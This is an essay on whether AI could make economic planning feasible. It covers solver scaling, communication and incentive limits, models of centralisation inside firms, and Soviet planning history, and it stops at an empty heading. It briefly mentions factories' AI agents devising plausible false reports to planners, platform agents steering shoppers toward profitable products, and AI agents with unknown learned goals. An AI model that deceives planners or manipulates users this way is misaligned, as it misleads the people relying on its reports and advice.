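The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet economy of 1983 at 12 million. In 2012, commercial software could solve a linear programme with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate figure for each product in each place. With a thousand places, which Shalizi considered a very low estimate, the plan has 12 billion variables and the solving time rises from one second to about a thousand years.

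He also considered ways around this. Accepting a less exact plan saves little time, because the number of steps depends only weakly on the accuracy. As far as anyone knew, computing only the prices and leaving the quantities to firms was no easier than computing the whole plan. Planners could divide the economy into parts and solve each separately, but all the parts compete for the same labour. If the planners ignored such connections, the computer solving each part would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between parts would resemble those of a market.

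Cockshott and Cottrell's program adds up the resources that a plan requires once someone has chosen the outputs and production methods. If the number of inputs per product stays the same, a table a thousand times larger takes only about a thousand times as long. Shalizi replied that they had solved a different problem, because the hard part is choosing the outputs and methods.

Shalizi is right about that program, but Cockshott had also written one that allocates limited stocks, described in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. It starts by dividing machines and materials among industries at random. It then scores each industry by how close its output is to the target, with heavy penalties for shortfalls, and moves stocks from industries with high scores to those with low ones. The program took a little over five minutes to balance about 3,700 industries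 on a computer that performed fewer than a million operations a second, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries.

This program still assumed one production method per product, so it could not choose between steel and aluminium. Cockshott (2019), in *How Feasible are Jack Ma's Proposals for Computerized Planning?*, later tested an ordinary linear programming package on the full problem and found that it became too slow for very detailed tables. He recommended an extended version of his own method instead. His finding supports Shalizi's warning about general-purpose software, but a planner using Cockshott's method may not need such software.

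Shalizi's formula gives an upper limit for any linear programme, but particular problems can be far easier. For example, the economist Lucas Engelhardt argued in 2013 that sharing out 80,000 goods among 6 billion people to maximise their total satisfaction would take the world's top supercomputers 10¹⁹ years. In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, the economist Cottrell (2021) called the problem unreal, since no planner could know everyone's tastes, but he solved a smaller version of it. His program moves each good from people who would miss it less than average to people who would gain more than average. With 10,000 people and 10,000 goods, it took about a minute on a desktop computer. From this he estimated that a supercomputer could solve the full problem in five minutes.

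The problem is so easy because the program can share out each good separately. Planning production is harder because every extra tonne of steel used for girders leaves less for pipes.

### What solvers could do by 2026

The fastest way to solve very large linear programmes now also relies on repeated correction. The computer starts by guessing both the plan and the shadow prices. If the plan uses too much of a resource, the computer raises that resource's price. If a product costs more at the current prices than it is worth, the computer makes less of it. Most of the work in each round is multiplication by a table of mostly zeros, which suits the graphics processors (GPUs) that also run AI models. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), these methods now rival the older ones, although experts had traditionally thought them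 too inaccurate for general use.

*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, September 2026) used this approach to solve a problem with 13.6 billion variables in 1,905 seconds, or about 32 minutes, on 76 GPUs. Shalizi expected a plan with fewer variables to take a thousand years to compute. The method is close to what Lange wanted his planning board to do, but the computer completed 4,600 rounds in that time, and no factory had to produce the wrong amount during the search.

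This problem, which the researchers generated artificially, is much easier than a national plan would be. It has 34 goods, each going from 20,000 factories to 20,000 warehouses and on to five stores, and most of its variables each represent shipments of one good along one route. The solution must satisfy only about 2 million constraints. A plan for 12 million products in a thousand places would need to balance supply and use for each product in each place. That requires at least 12 billion constraints, about 6,000 times as many.

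The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. Deza and colleagues could not solve a problem with only 32 million variables, which involved locating heat sources from temperature readings. An easier version of the same size took eight hours and 935,040 rounds. Nobody can tell from the record of 13.6 billion variables whether a detailed national plan would be more like the shipping problem or the heat problem.

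Companies already solve very large linear programmes routinely. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) describes systems that repeatedly solve matching problems with billions of variables and hundreds of millions of constraints under tight time limits. The regular structure of these problems makes them easy to divide among processors. A planner who grouped products into a few million categories would face a problem of similar size, though it would probably be harder to divide. Robbins's objection that planners could never do the sums is therefore weak when the plan is this coarse, though it remains unproven for a fully detailed plan.

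### Fixed costs

Linear programming assumes that a factory can make any fraction of its output for the same fraction of the cost. Shalizi's counterexample is a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and most of its fuel even if the plane is nearly empty. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex because a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. For example, averaging a plan that includes an airline route with one that doesn't would call for half a route.

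Suppose a town needs 60 tonnes of cement. It can import cement at 2.5 a tonne, or build a plant that costs 100, can make up to 100 tonnes, and uses inputs worth 1 for each tonne. A linear programme spreads the cost of the plant over its full capacity, so local cement appears to cost 2 a tonne, and the solution is to build 60 per cent of a plant for a total of 120. But the town can only build a whole plant, which brings the total to 160, while importing costs 150. Rounding the solution up to one plant would therefore be a mistake. If the town needed 70 tonnes, building the plant would be right, because the total would be 170, compared with 175 for imports.

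A planner deciding whether to build one plant has only two options to compare, but with 50 possible plants that could serve the same towns, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, combinations. Good software rules out most of these without checking them one by one, but Shalizi knew of no general method that always does so quickly. Software does better in practice than this worst case suggests. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) noted that software could already find the best division of hundreds of indivisible items, and a nearly best division of thousands. AI may well improve on this by learning which combinations are worth trying, though the planner could then have a good plan without proof that it was the best.

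Fixed costs cause trouble for markets too. If one large plant can supply everyone more cheaply than two, competition may leave a single seller, who can charge too much. Cockshott and Cottrell argue more broadly that a market cannot solve problems that are too hard for any computer, because it is also made of people and machines with limited computing power. The fair comparison is between an imperfect plan and an imperfect market, and theorems about finding the exact best outcome do not show which would be better.

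### What people have to tell the planner

Even a planner with unlimited computing power needs information that other people hold. Mathematicians can measure how much of it must be sent. Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* starts with one object and two people who might use it. For example, a shipyard and a builder might each value a crane at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each needs two bits, or two yes-or-no answers, to report its valuation, so full reports from both take four bits.

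Two bits are enough, however. The shipyard first announces whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). If it is low, the builder takes the crane unless its own value is 0. If it is high, the builder takes the crane only if its own value is 3. The crane always goes to whoever values it more, or to either of them if they value it equally.

The conversation contains enough information to work out a price, although nobody mentioned one. If the shipyard announces "low" and the builder takes the crane, the shipyard's value is at most 1 and the builder's is at least 1. At a price of 1, the builder would have been willing to buy the crane and the shipyard would have been willing to go without it. The same reasoning gives a price for each of the other three outcomes.

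In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, studied how much information is needed to confirm that an allocation of goods wastes nothing. They proved that a price system does this with as few numbers as any method meeting certain technical conditions. Their results apply to convex economies, in which people can divide goods as finely as they like and there are no fixed costs. If N people start with fixed endowments of L goods, the price system uses N × (L − 1) numbers, which are the relative prices and the amounts that people receive. With 1,000 people and 100 goods, that is 99,000 numbers, whereas a full description of people's tastes would take infinitely many. Hayek had argued something similar in words. But confirming a good allocation is easier than finding one, and the proofs do not establish how long it would take to find the right prices.

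Nisan and Segal extended the argument to indivisible goods. They proved that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal supporting prices, at which everyone would choose what the plan gives them. This holds even if everyone is honest. The reason is the same as with the crane. By the time the procedure ends, each person's answers have ruled out some of their possible values. The plan must be best for every combination of the values that remain, which is possible only if some prices fit between them.

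The prices may be complicated. Suppose there is also a truck. The crane and truck together are worth 3 to the builder, but either alone is worth nothing. Either one is worth 2 to the shipyard, which gains nothing more from having both. The builder should get the pair. But the shipyard will want one of them unless each costs at least 2, and then the pair costs at least 4, which is more than the builder will pay. No separate prices for the crane and truck will work, so the planner needs a price for the pair.

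L items can be combined in 2^L − 1 ways, and each combination may need its own price, so 3 items may need 7 prices and 30 items more than a billion. Accepting a roughly good allocation does not always make the problem manageable. Nisan and Segal show that with two users and 40 items, any procedure guaranteed to do better than giving everything to one user may need to communicate about 138 billion bits. They calculate that a typist would take 164 years to type that much.

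An AI agent with a connection that carries a billion bits a second could send those 138 billion bits in just over two minutes. But with 100 items the minimum is about 10²⁹ bits, which would take more than 3 billion years to send even at a trillion bits a second. Faster machines therefore let a planner handle only a few dozen more items.

These figures are for the worst case, in which the items might fit together in any way. If the items are substitutes, so that a rise in one item's price never makes people want less of another, one price per item is enough and a procedure can find the prices quickly. If all the items are identical, people can get close to the best allocation with very few messages. Most of an economy probably lies between these easier cases and the worst case. For example, a factory owner cares which machines the factory can combine, but not about every possible combination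 of machines in the country.

An AI planner might also need to ask less because it already knows more. Nisan and Segal's results concern information that only the participants have. If an AI could predict from past records that the builder needs the crane and truck together, it would not need to ask about the other combinations. If it already knew everyone's values, nobody would have to send anything. Nisan and Segal show that for some patterns of uncertainty even the average amount of communication remains enormous, although they do not claim that those patterns are realistic. The theorem does not determine how much an AI could predict in practice.

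The theorem also doesn't prove that an economy needs markets, because a planner can obtain the necessary prices by asking questions, as with the crane. In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a scheme in which planners send each firm a production target, and any firm that cannot meet its target replies with one it can. Shalizi notes in his notebook that, strictly, the firm must also supply a separating hyperplane, which in practice means stating how much of one product it would have to give up to make more of another. Those rates are relative prices, so planners who tried to do without prices would still have to collect the same information.

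### Why informants may misreport

Now suppose the manager of the girder line falsely tells the planner that a batch takes 3 tonnes of steel, when it takes 2. The computer correctly solves the problem using this false number, and the best plan becomes 10 batches of girders and 30 of pipes, worth 90 instead of 100. The girder line receives 30 tonnes of steel and uses 20, so the manager has 10 tonnes in reserve. The shadow price of steel falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the plan is worth less.

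Shalizi's claim that mathematics has no good way of dealing with people who lie to planners is too pessimistic for some decisions. Economists call a procedure incentive-compatible if people do best by telling the truth. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method has this property. It makes each participant pay for the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose the crane is worth 3 to the shipyard and 2 to the builder. The shipyard gets it and pays 2, which is what the builder loses by going without. If the crane were worth only 1 to the shipyard, it could win by claiming 3, but it would pay 2 for something worth 1. If the crane is worth 3 to the shipyard and it claims 1, it loses the crane and misses a gain of 1. The shipyard has no reason to lie, because its report affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins. Nisan and Segal show that working out these payments for N participants multiplies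 the amount of communication by at most N + 1.

The method works only if participants care about the money. A state-owned shipyard whose losses the ministry always covers can claim 3 every time. The method also deals with only one decision at a time. A mill manager who admits that the mill can make 120,000 tonnes may get a target of 130,000 next year, and no payment for this year's steel makes up for that. Two firms could also agree to understate their values to keep their payments low.

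AI could make some lies easier to catch. A planner with reliable scales and cameras could compare the steel entering the girder line with the girders leaving it, and find the missing tonne. It is harder to check what a factory could have done with a better method it never tried. If factories have their own AI agents, those agents may be just as good at devising false reports that look plausible.

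### Prices or orders

A planner who cannot learn a mill's exact costs can either order a quantity or announce a price and let the mill decide how much to make. In 1974 Weitzman worked out when each is better.

Suppose the planner expects the best output to be a certain amount, and can either order that amount or set the price that should lead the mill to choose it. The mill then learns that its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, is higher than the planner expected by an amount θ. Under an order, it makes the same amount anyway. Under a price, it changes its output by h, until its marginal cost again equals the price. If marginal cost rises by C″ with each extra unit, then

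θ + C″h = 0, so h = −θ/C″

Each extra unit is also worth less to users than the one before, so the marginal benefit changes by B″ per unit, where B″ is negative. Compared with obeying the order, the change in output is worth

−θh + (B″ − C″)h²/2 = θ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

The planner does not know θ in advance, but if its average is zero and its variance is s², the average value of θ² is s². The expected advantage of a price over an order is therefore

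advantage = s²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

Suppose s² = 4 and C″ = 2. If B″ = −1, the advantage of a price over an order is +0.5, so the planner should set a price. If B″ = −4, the advantage is −1, so the planner should give an order.

Suppose marginal cost turns out 2 higher than expected. A mill facing a set price cuts output by 1 unit, while a mill ordered to produce a set quantity does not cut it at all. If B″ = −1, the best cut is two thirds of a unit, so the price leads to output closer to the best level. If B″ = −4, users suffer more from going short and the best cut is only one third of a unit, so the order gets closer. Orders therefore suit goods such as hospital oxygen, where a small shortage does great harm, and prices suit goods such as ordinary steel, because many users can wait or switch.

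An AI that estimated costs more accurately would reduce s²:

| Variance of the planner's uncertainty (s²) | Advantage of a price when B″ = −1 | Advantage of a price when B″ = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| 0.04 | +0.005 | −0.01 |

Better information makes the choice between prices and orders matter less, but it doesn't change which is better, because that depends only on whether C″ is larger than the size of B″. The formula assumes that the planner knows both slopes, that marginal costs and benefits change at a steady rate, and that the mill responds to the price by maximising its profit. It also covers a single decision, and an AI planner that could revise its orders every hour would face less uncertainty each time. But a planner who switched from prices to orders for ordinary steel because AI had improved its cost estimates would still be making a mistake,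 although the resulting loss would be smaller than before.

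## Economic models of who decides when AI can absorb local knowledge

Market economies already rely heavily on orders, because most work happens inside firms. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager told him to, not because the other department offered more money. The British economist Ronald Coase gave this example in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) and asked why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate production. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he recalled that the question had puzzled him as a student. Lenin had said that Russia's economy would run as one big factory, and many Western economists thought this impossible, yet the West itself had extremely large factories.

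Coase answered that using a market takes time and money. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract, inspect the goods and settle disputes. Some contracts are hard to write in advance. A café that needs a baker for three years cannot list every cake it will want, so the baker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. Coase thought a firm consists of such relationships.

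Planning inside a firm has costs too, and Coase argued that competition leads to the right amount of it. A firm survives only if it organises a job more cheaply than either the market or another firm would. AI could change whether many jobs are done inside firms or bought on the market, all at once, because it affects the costs of both managing and buying.

### Decisions that moved to headquarters

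Computers began moving decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, ran its shops in the 1980s. Headquarters used software to forecast the day's customers and tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

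Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 a private satellite network gave headquarters the sales of each item in each store as they happened. By 1991 its software was also generating orders for individual stores and sharing live data with suppliers. Headquarters staff, not store managers, chose what each store would stock.

Both systems used facts a computer could count rather than tacit knowledge, but they show that a company may take decisions away from local managers once it has the facts.

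Moving knowledge also changes who gets the money. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) describes a wholesaler who develops a product and a retailer who learns what customers want. Neither can write the other's effort into a contract, so they bargain afterwards and split the revenue equally. Each bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of what that effort adds, so both put in less than would be best for the pair. With the paper's formulas scaled up to round numbers, the pair earn $8,000 in revenue, and each keeps $3,000 after subtracting $1,000 for its effort.

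Now suppose the wholesaler's software gives it as much information about local demand as the retailer has. The wholesaler can then hire the retailer as ordinary labour and pay only the cost of the retailer's effort. Revenue doubles to $16,000, and each side's effort costs $4,000. The total gain rises from $6,000 to $8,000, but the wholesaler keeps all $8,000.

The retailer therefore has good reason to hide what it knows. In principle the wholesaler could buy the knowledge, since it gains $5,000 and the retailer loses only $3,000. But if a hundred other shops could supply much the same data, each shop has little bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and Benzell make this point about ordinary people negotiating over their personal data.

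### Who should own the oven

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a more general model of the same problem, with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each café has a physical asset, such as an oven, and a knowledge asset, which is what the manager knows about the neighbourhood. The three first agree on who will own each asset. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning which cakes sell on Sundays. Finally, they produce together and bargain over the proceeds.

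All three end up working together whoever owns the ovens. Ownership matters because it determines what each of them would have if the bargaining failed, and therefore how much effort is worth making beforehand. A manager who owns her oven could go on selling cakes without headquarters, so she gains more from getting to know her customers than a manager who doesn't own one.

If nobody can transfer the managers' knowledge, local ownership is always better in this model. Owning both ovens does not help headquarters bargain with one manager, because the other oven is useless without the other manager's knowledge. Headquarters therefore puts in the same effort whether or not it owns the ovens, while the managers work harder if they own them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig thus reach Hayek's conclusion about the "man on the spot" through a bargaining model.

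The result can change if AI makes the knowledge transferable, because headquarters can then own both the oven and the knowledge. The result then depends on the coordination gain, λ, and local autonomy, a. The coordination gain is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs the cafés jointly. Local autonomy is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could still obtain without headquarters.

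The bargaining rule imagines the three parties joining in random order and pays each one what it adds on arrival. This gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager adds when only headquarters has joined, and 1/2 to what she could produce alone. (The remaining weight, 1/3, is on what she adds when everyone works together, which is the same under either owner.) Under central ownership she has no fallback, but λ raises what she adds with headquarters. Her incentive to make an effort is therefore stronger under central ownership if

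λ/6 > 1/6 + a/2, which means λ > 1 + 3a

Headquarters also works at least as hard when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager alone could obtain 30 per cent of the value, λ must exceed 1.9.

### When headquarters cannot keep up

With many cafés, headquarters may have the information but be unable to process it all. Suppose there are N cafés and it can process only K of them in time to act. The coordination gain then reaches only those K, and the condition becomes

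λ > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés, the coordination gain must exceed these values:

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | No local autonomy (a = 0) | a = 0.3 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

An AI system that let headquarters follow all 100 cafés instead of 20 would cut the threshold from about 6.5 to about 1.3 when a is 0.3. Central ownership is certainly better in the model when λ is above the threshold, but it may also be better when λ is below it, for example because headquarters' own effort is especially valuable. The table therefore does not show the point at which local ownership stops being best.

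Some of the model's assumptions favour headquarters. In the model, managers cannot make deals with each other, although real independent cafés could share a delivery van without selling their ovens. The formula also uses the same λ for any combination of cafés, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. Two cafés on the same street probably gain more from joint management than two on different continents.

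Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that machines can also multiply the contingencies a planner has to consider. If AI doubled both N and K, the threshold would hardly move. They also accept that AI may handle rare situations badly, that a local machine can react faster than a distant one, and that laws or preferences may keep people in charge of some decisions. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

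A more basic difficulty is that the model is about human effort. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design AI agents that do not shirk. If AI agents ran the cafés and headquarters, and worked equally hard for any owner, ownership would no longer affect effort, and the model would give no reason to prefer central or local ownership. Hadfield and Koh also warn that nobody can be sure what goals an AI agent has learned, so an owner might still need to worry about what it does with its authority.

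### Large firms before AI

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, greater concentration and less freedom for local managers. As early evidence, they report that the four largest American retailers had under 15 per cent of retail sales in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

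Most of this consolidation happened before AI could do much of a manager's job, and computers cannot explain all of it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that small independent shops had 70 per cent of American retail sales in 1948. By 1977, ten years before Walmart's satellite network, the share of single-shop businesses had fallen to about half, according to census studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite.

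National figures can also mislead, because a chain that opens in another town raises its national share even if shoppers there gain a choice. The new store can still take sales from local shops. In Independence, Iowa, Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year there, while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. The other $7.9 million presumably came from existing shops, and a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years.

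A large market share also does not prove that headquarters makes the decisions. A chain with a tenth of national sales could let its store managers choose their own stock. Even a combined 40 per cent share for the top four firms is far from a monopoly. If each had 10 per cent, together they would add only 400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Studies of information technology are more useful because they compare firms. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found in 2023 that firms investing heavily in it grew, more in sales than in staff. The economist James Bessen found that large investments in software came before increases in market share. This order makes it less likely that firms bought the software because they were already succeeding, though well-run companies may be better at both buying software and winning customers.

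There is much less evidence about AI itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave for future research whether companies that adopt AI centralise their decisions and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes, as hypotheses for researchers to test, that more effective AI and more data will lead to further centralisation and less autonomy in most jobs, except those that manage the AI.

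Past trends may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which a firm's AI agents produce training data as they work, and the firm copies each resulting improvement to all of them. They also discuss a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which AI makes it cheaper for one firm to maintain many different skills. If industries also come to need similar skills, the economy can switch suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across all industries. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm need not have market power, since it may face large rivals in every industry.

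### Knowledge that flows outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. A café franchiser knows how to run advertising and a supply chain, while local managers can find most of what they need to do in its manual. If AI made the franchiser's expertise available to everyone, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain.

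Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but think headquarters would keep its advantage where local units depend heavily on one another. That seems right for a delivery network, where one late lorry delays the next. It is less convincing for cafés, which can mostly open and close without affecting each other. The direction of the shift may therefore differ between industries, even if they all use the same AI.

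Goldfarb next argues that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. He cites a 2025 experiment in which people working alone with AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which give small sellers payment systems, logistics and data analysis while leaving them to run their own businesses. But a platform that can see every seller's transactions may end up in the position of Brynjolfsson and Benzell's wholesaler, able to take most of the profit even though the sellers still make the decisions.

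He also expects AI to spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and by late 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI should spread less widely. But the rapid adoption of a cheap product does not show that a café owner will be able to afford as much compute as a national chain, or have access to the same models. Goldfarb himself makes his forecast conditional on competition between AI developers and on regulators allowing open models.

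He sees risks as well as benefits in decentralisation, since putting powerful AI in many hands could make cyberattacks easier to carry out and advanced weapons easier to obtain.

### AI as a worker or an adviser

Authority in a firm often depends on who handles the unusual cases. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which workers deal with routine problems and refer the rest to an expert. If a worker can solve a share z of problems, and each request for help takes a share h of the expert's time, one expert can support this many workers:

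n = 1/(h × (1 − z))

For example, if workers can solve 60 per cent of problems and each request takes a tenth of the expert's time, the expert can support 25 of them. If workers can solve 80 per cent, the expert can support 50.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. If these agents know about as much as the human workers, firms use them for routine work and the best experts switch to supervising them. Some human workers become advisers. Those who stay in routine work get less knowledgeable advisers than before, and the least knowledgeable people lose income unless the AI is good enough. If the AI knows as much as the experts, firms use it as an adviser and some experts move down into routine work. The least and most knowledgeable people gain, while those who know about as much as the AI lose.

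The results also depend on whether AI can act alone. If technology or regulation restricts it to giving advice, the least knowledgeable people benefit most, because it helps them without competing for their jobs, but total output is lower because some compute goes unused. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements that fits the case in which AI works independently. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, advertisements for basic office jobs fell while those for executives rose, though the timing alone does not prove that AI was the cause.

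In this model AI never creates a dominant firm, because Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI on equal terms, and competition reduces all profits to zero. They justify using a single AI by arguing that compute can switch easily to whichever system performs best. The result is an economy of many competing firms in which one AI system may handle a large share of the difficult cases. Whether that counts as decentralised depends on who controls the system, but the model has no AI supplier with power over its customers.

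Their main results also assume that there is more work available than people and AI agents together can do. In an extension where compute exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, which could be nearly everybody if the AI is transformative.

### Cheaper buying and cheaper managing

AI could also shrink firms by making markets easier to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. Coase used the cost of these tasks to explain why firms exist.

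Suppose a café chain needs its accounts done. A specialist firm can do the work for $90,000, while the chain's own staff would cost $95,000. The chain also has to pay for finding and checking the specialist, or for managing its staff:

| Situation | Buy from the specialist | Do the work in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $90,000 + $15,000 = $105,000 | $95,000 + $6,000 = $101,000 |
| AI cuts the cost of buying and of managing | $90,000 + $3,000 = $93,000 | $95,000 + $2,000 = $97,000 |
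| AI also gives the chain the specialist's skill | $90,000 + $3,000 = $93,000 | $90,000 + $2,000 = $92,000 |

The chain starts by doing its own accounts, switches to the specialist when AI makes buying cheap, and takes the work back when AI can also copy the specialist's skill. Lower transaction costs therefore don't guarantee smaller firms. A small policy change can also reverse the chain's choice. Coase observed that a sales tax falls on purchases but not on the same work done inside a firm. If AI had cut only the costs of buying and managing, a 5 per cent tax on the specialist's fee would add $4,500 and make in-house work cheaper again.

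This kind of unbundling may also affect AI companies. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), customers in fields such as law and accounting used to buy complete AI packages because connecting separate components was too much trouble. An AI agent can now connect many of them, so customers have less reason to pay for the whole package. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that the savings will be uneven. If all of a company's records are in one supplier's system, moving them may cost more than an agent could save elsewhere.

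Responsibility is another obstacle to buying. If an outside agent prepares the café chain's accounts and gets them wrong, somebody has to answer for the mistakes. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that the usual comparison of market and management costs leaves out this question of responsibility when several companies' systems contribute to one result. A firm may keep work in-house simply because it is then clear who has to answer for it.

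Some managerial work may also resist automation. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) divides a manager's work into routine supervision, which AI can reduce, and decisions about which course to take, which may still need a manager's attention. It cites a 2026 benchmark in which AI models chose correctly 62.3 per cent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0 per cent when it would emerge only after substantial further work. More reasoning made little overall difference. This fits the idea that some decisions require an experiment, although the benchmark does not measure how much managerial work involves such decisions.

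Cheap agents can create problems in markets too. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. If an agent can write a personal letter to every employer at almost no cost, employers receive too many letters to pick out the best candidates. A shopping platform may also insist that customers use its own agent, which could steer them towards the products that earn it the most. And if the best agents come only from companies that build their own AI models, the supply of agents may be as concentrated as the supply of models.

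### From one firm to a whole economy

Goldfarb has "quibbles with the leap" from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model to conclusions about command economies and socialism. He adds that making the same leap from his own argument would mean predicting "a new era of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". He leaves the question to others, but there are good reasons for his doubt.

A café chain, like OpenAI, plans inside a market, so the model can treat the value of what the cafés produce as known. A ministry that owned every café, steel mill and hospital would first have to work out what their outputs were worth, and it could not learn how many cakes to give up for a surgical operation by absorbing a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood.

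The model also compares one headquarters with independent managers, and leaves out rival headquarters. Even if each chain should centralise, several centralised chains could still compete for the same customers. Merging them all would be justified only if joint management brought large additional gains across the whole economy. Such gains are plausible for steel, rail and coal, where each industry needs the others' output. For a bakery and a shipyard, λ is probably close to 1, and the condition for central ownership then fails whenever local managers have any autonomy, even if headquarters can process everything.

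Consent also matters. In the model, the parties choose their ownership arrangement together. Coase similarly observed in a footnote that economic planning is imposed on industry while firms arise voluntarily. Dealing with a firm can be less voluntary than this suggests. The mayor of Independence said of his town's decision, "You simply cannot beat Wal-Mart, so we joined them." But the town's shoppers could still leave Walmart for another chain, and a firm that centralises too much can sell a division or go back to buying from outside. People and firms lose these options once a state has closed the alternatives.

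Centralised firms could still make state control more likely. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large companies can lobby more effectively and may control what the public reads, and that people may invest less in education if their knowledge gives them less bargaining power. They argue that the political outcome will depend on how accountable the companies are.

AI could also lead to state control more directly, by making it easier for a state to take over an economy, whether or not the state would run it well. If a government seizes a café chain whose managers carry the important knowledge in their heads, the managers can leave or withhold their effort. But if that knowledge is in the company's AI systems, the government gets it with the company's other assets.

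## The historical record of planning, computers and market reform

The Soviet government owned nearly every factory in the country, but for sixty years it struggled to find out what they could produce. From 1928 it ran them through five-year and annual plans, which Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, put together from the reports of ministries and factory managers.

### How Gosplan planned

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a two-column account for a single product. For steel, one column listed the year's expected output, imports and stocks, and the other listed each ministry's requests. If requests exceeded supply, planners could raise the mills' target, assume that factories would use less steel per machine, or give less to users they considered unimportant, usually the makers of consumer goods.

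Each correction upset other balances, because making more steel uses steel and power. In the two-product economy that illustrated Leontief's method, covering a shortage of 6 units of steel requires producing 9 more units of steel and 4 more of power. Planners working by hand could follow such effects for only a step or two, and the remaining shortages fell on low-priority users.

The balances also covered very few products. *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) cites a mid-1980s count of 24 million different items made in Soviet factories, twice Nove's figure for 1983. Gosplan balanced 2,000 goods in its annual plans. The state supply agency, Gossnab, and the industrial ministries tracked more, bringing the total to about 200,000. For everything else, planners set targets for broad groups, so a factory could meet its quota of pumps without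 making the pump that a chemical plant needed. Nobody made a plan for all 24 million items, so the Soviet record is evidence about coarse planning and cannot show how such a detailed plan would have performed.

For most targets, planners started with the previous year's output and added a few per cent. Economists call this the ratchet, because a target that has gone up rarely comes down. For example, a mill that can make 120,000 tonnes might have a target of 100,000, with a bonus for the manager whenever it meets the target. Planners set each new target 3 per cent above last year's output. If the mill makes 120,000 tonnes, the manager gets his bonus this year but a target of 123,600 next year, which he cannot meet. If it makes exactly what the plan requires each year, he gets the bonus seven years in a row, but the mill produces 20,000 tonnes less than it could in the first year.

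Managers also asked for more than they needed. Supplies often came late and a missed target cost a manager his bonus, so he ordered extra steel and kept spare workers for the rush at the end of the month. His stockpile left other factories short, which gave their managers a reason to hoard too. Many factories employed fixers who travelled the country swapping surplus materials for missing ones. The ministries might have exposed the false reports, but they had their own targets to meet. *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning* (Andreff, 2026) describes cheating at every level from the factory to the ministry.

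Honest managers could also do damage if their targets measured the wrong thing. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained that chandelier makers whose targets were set in tonnes were making the heaviest chandeliers they could.

### Growth and productivity

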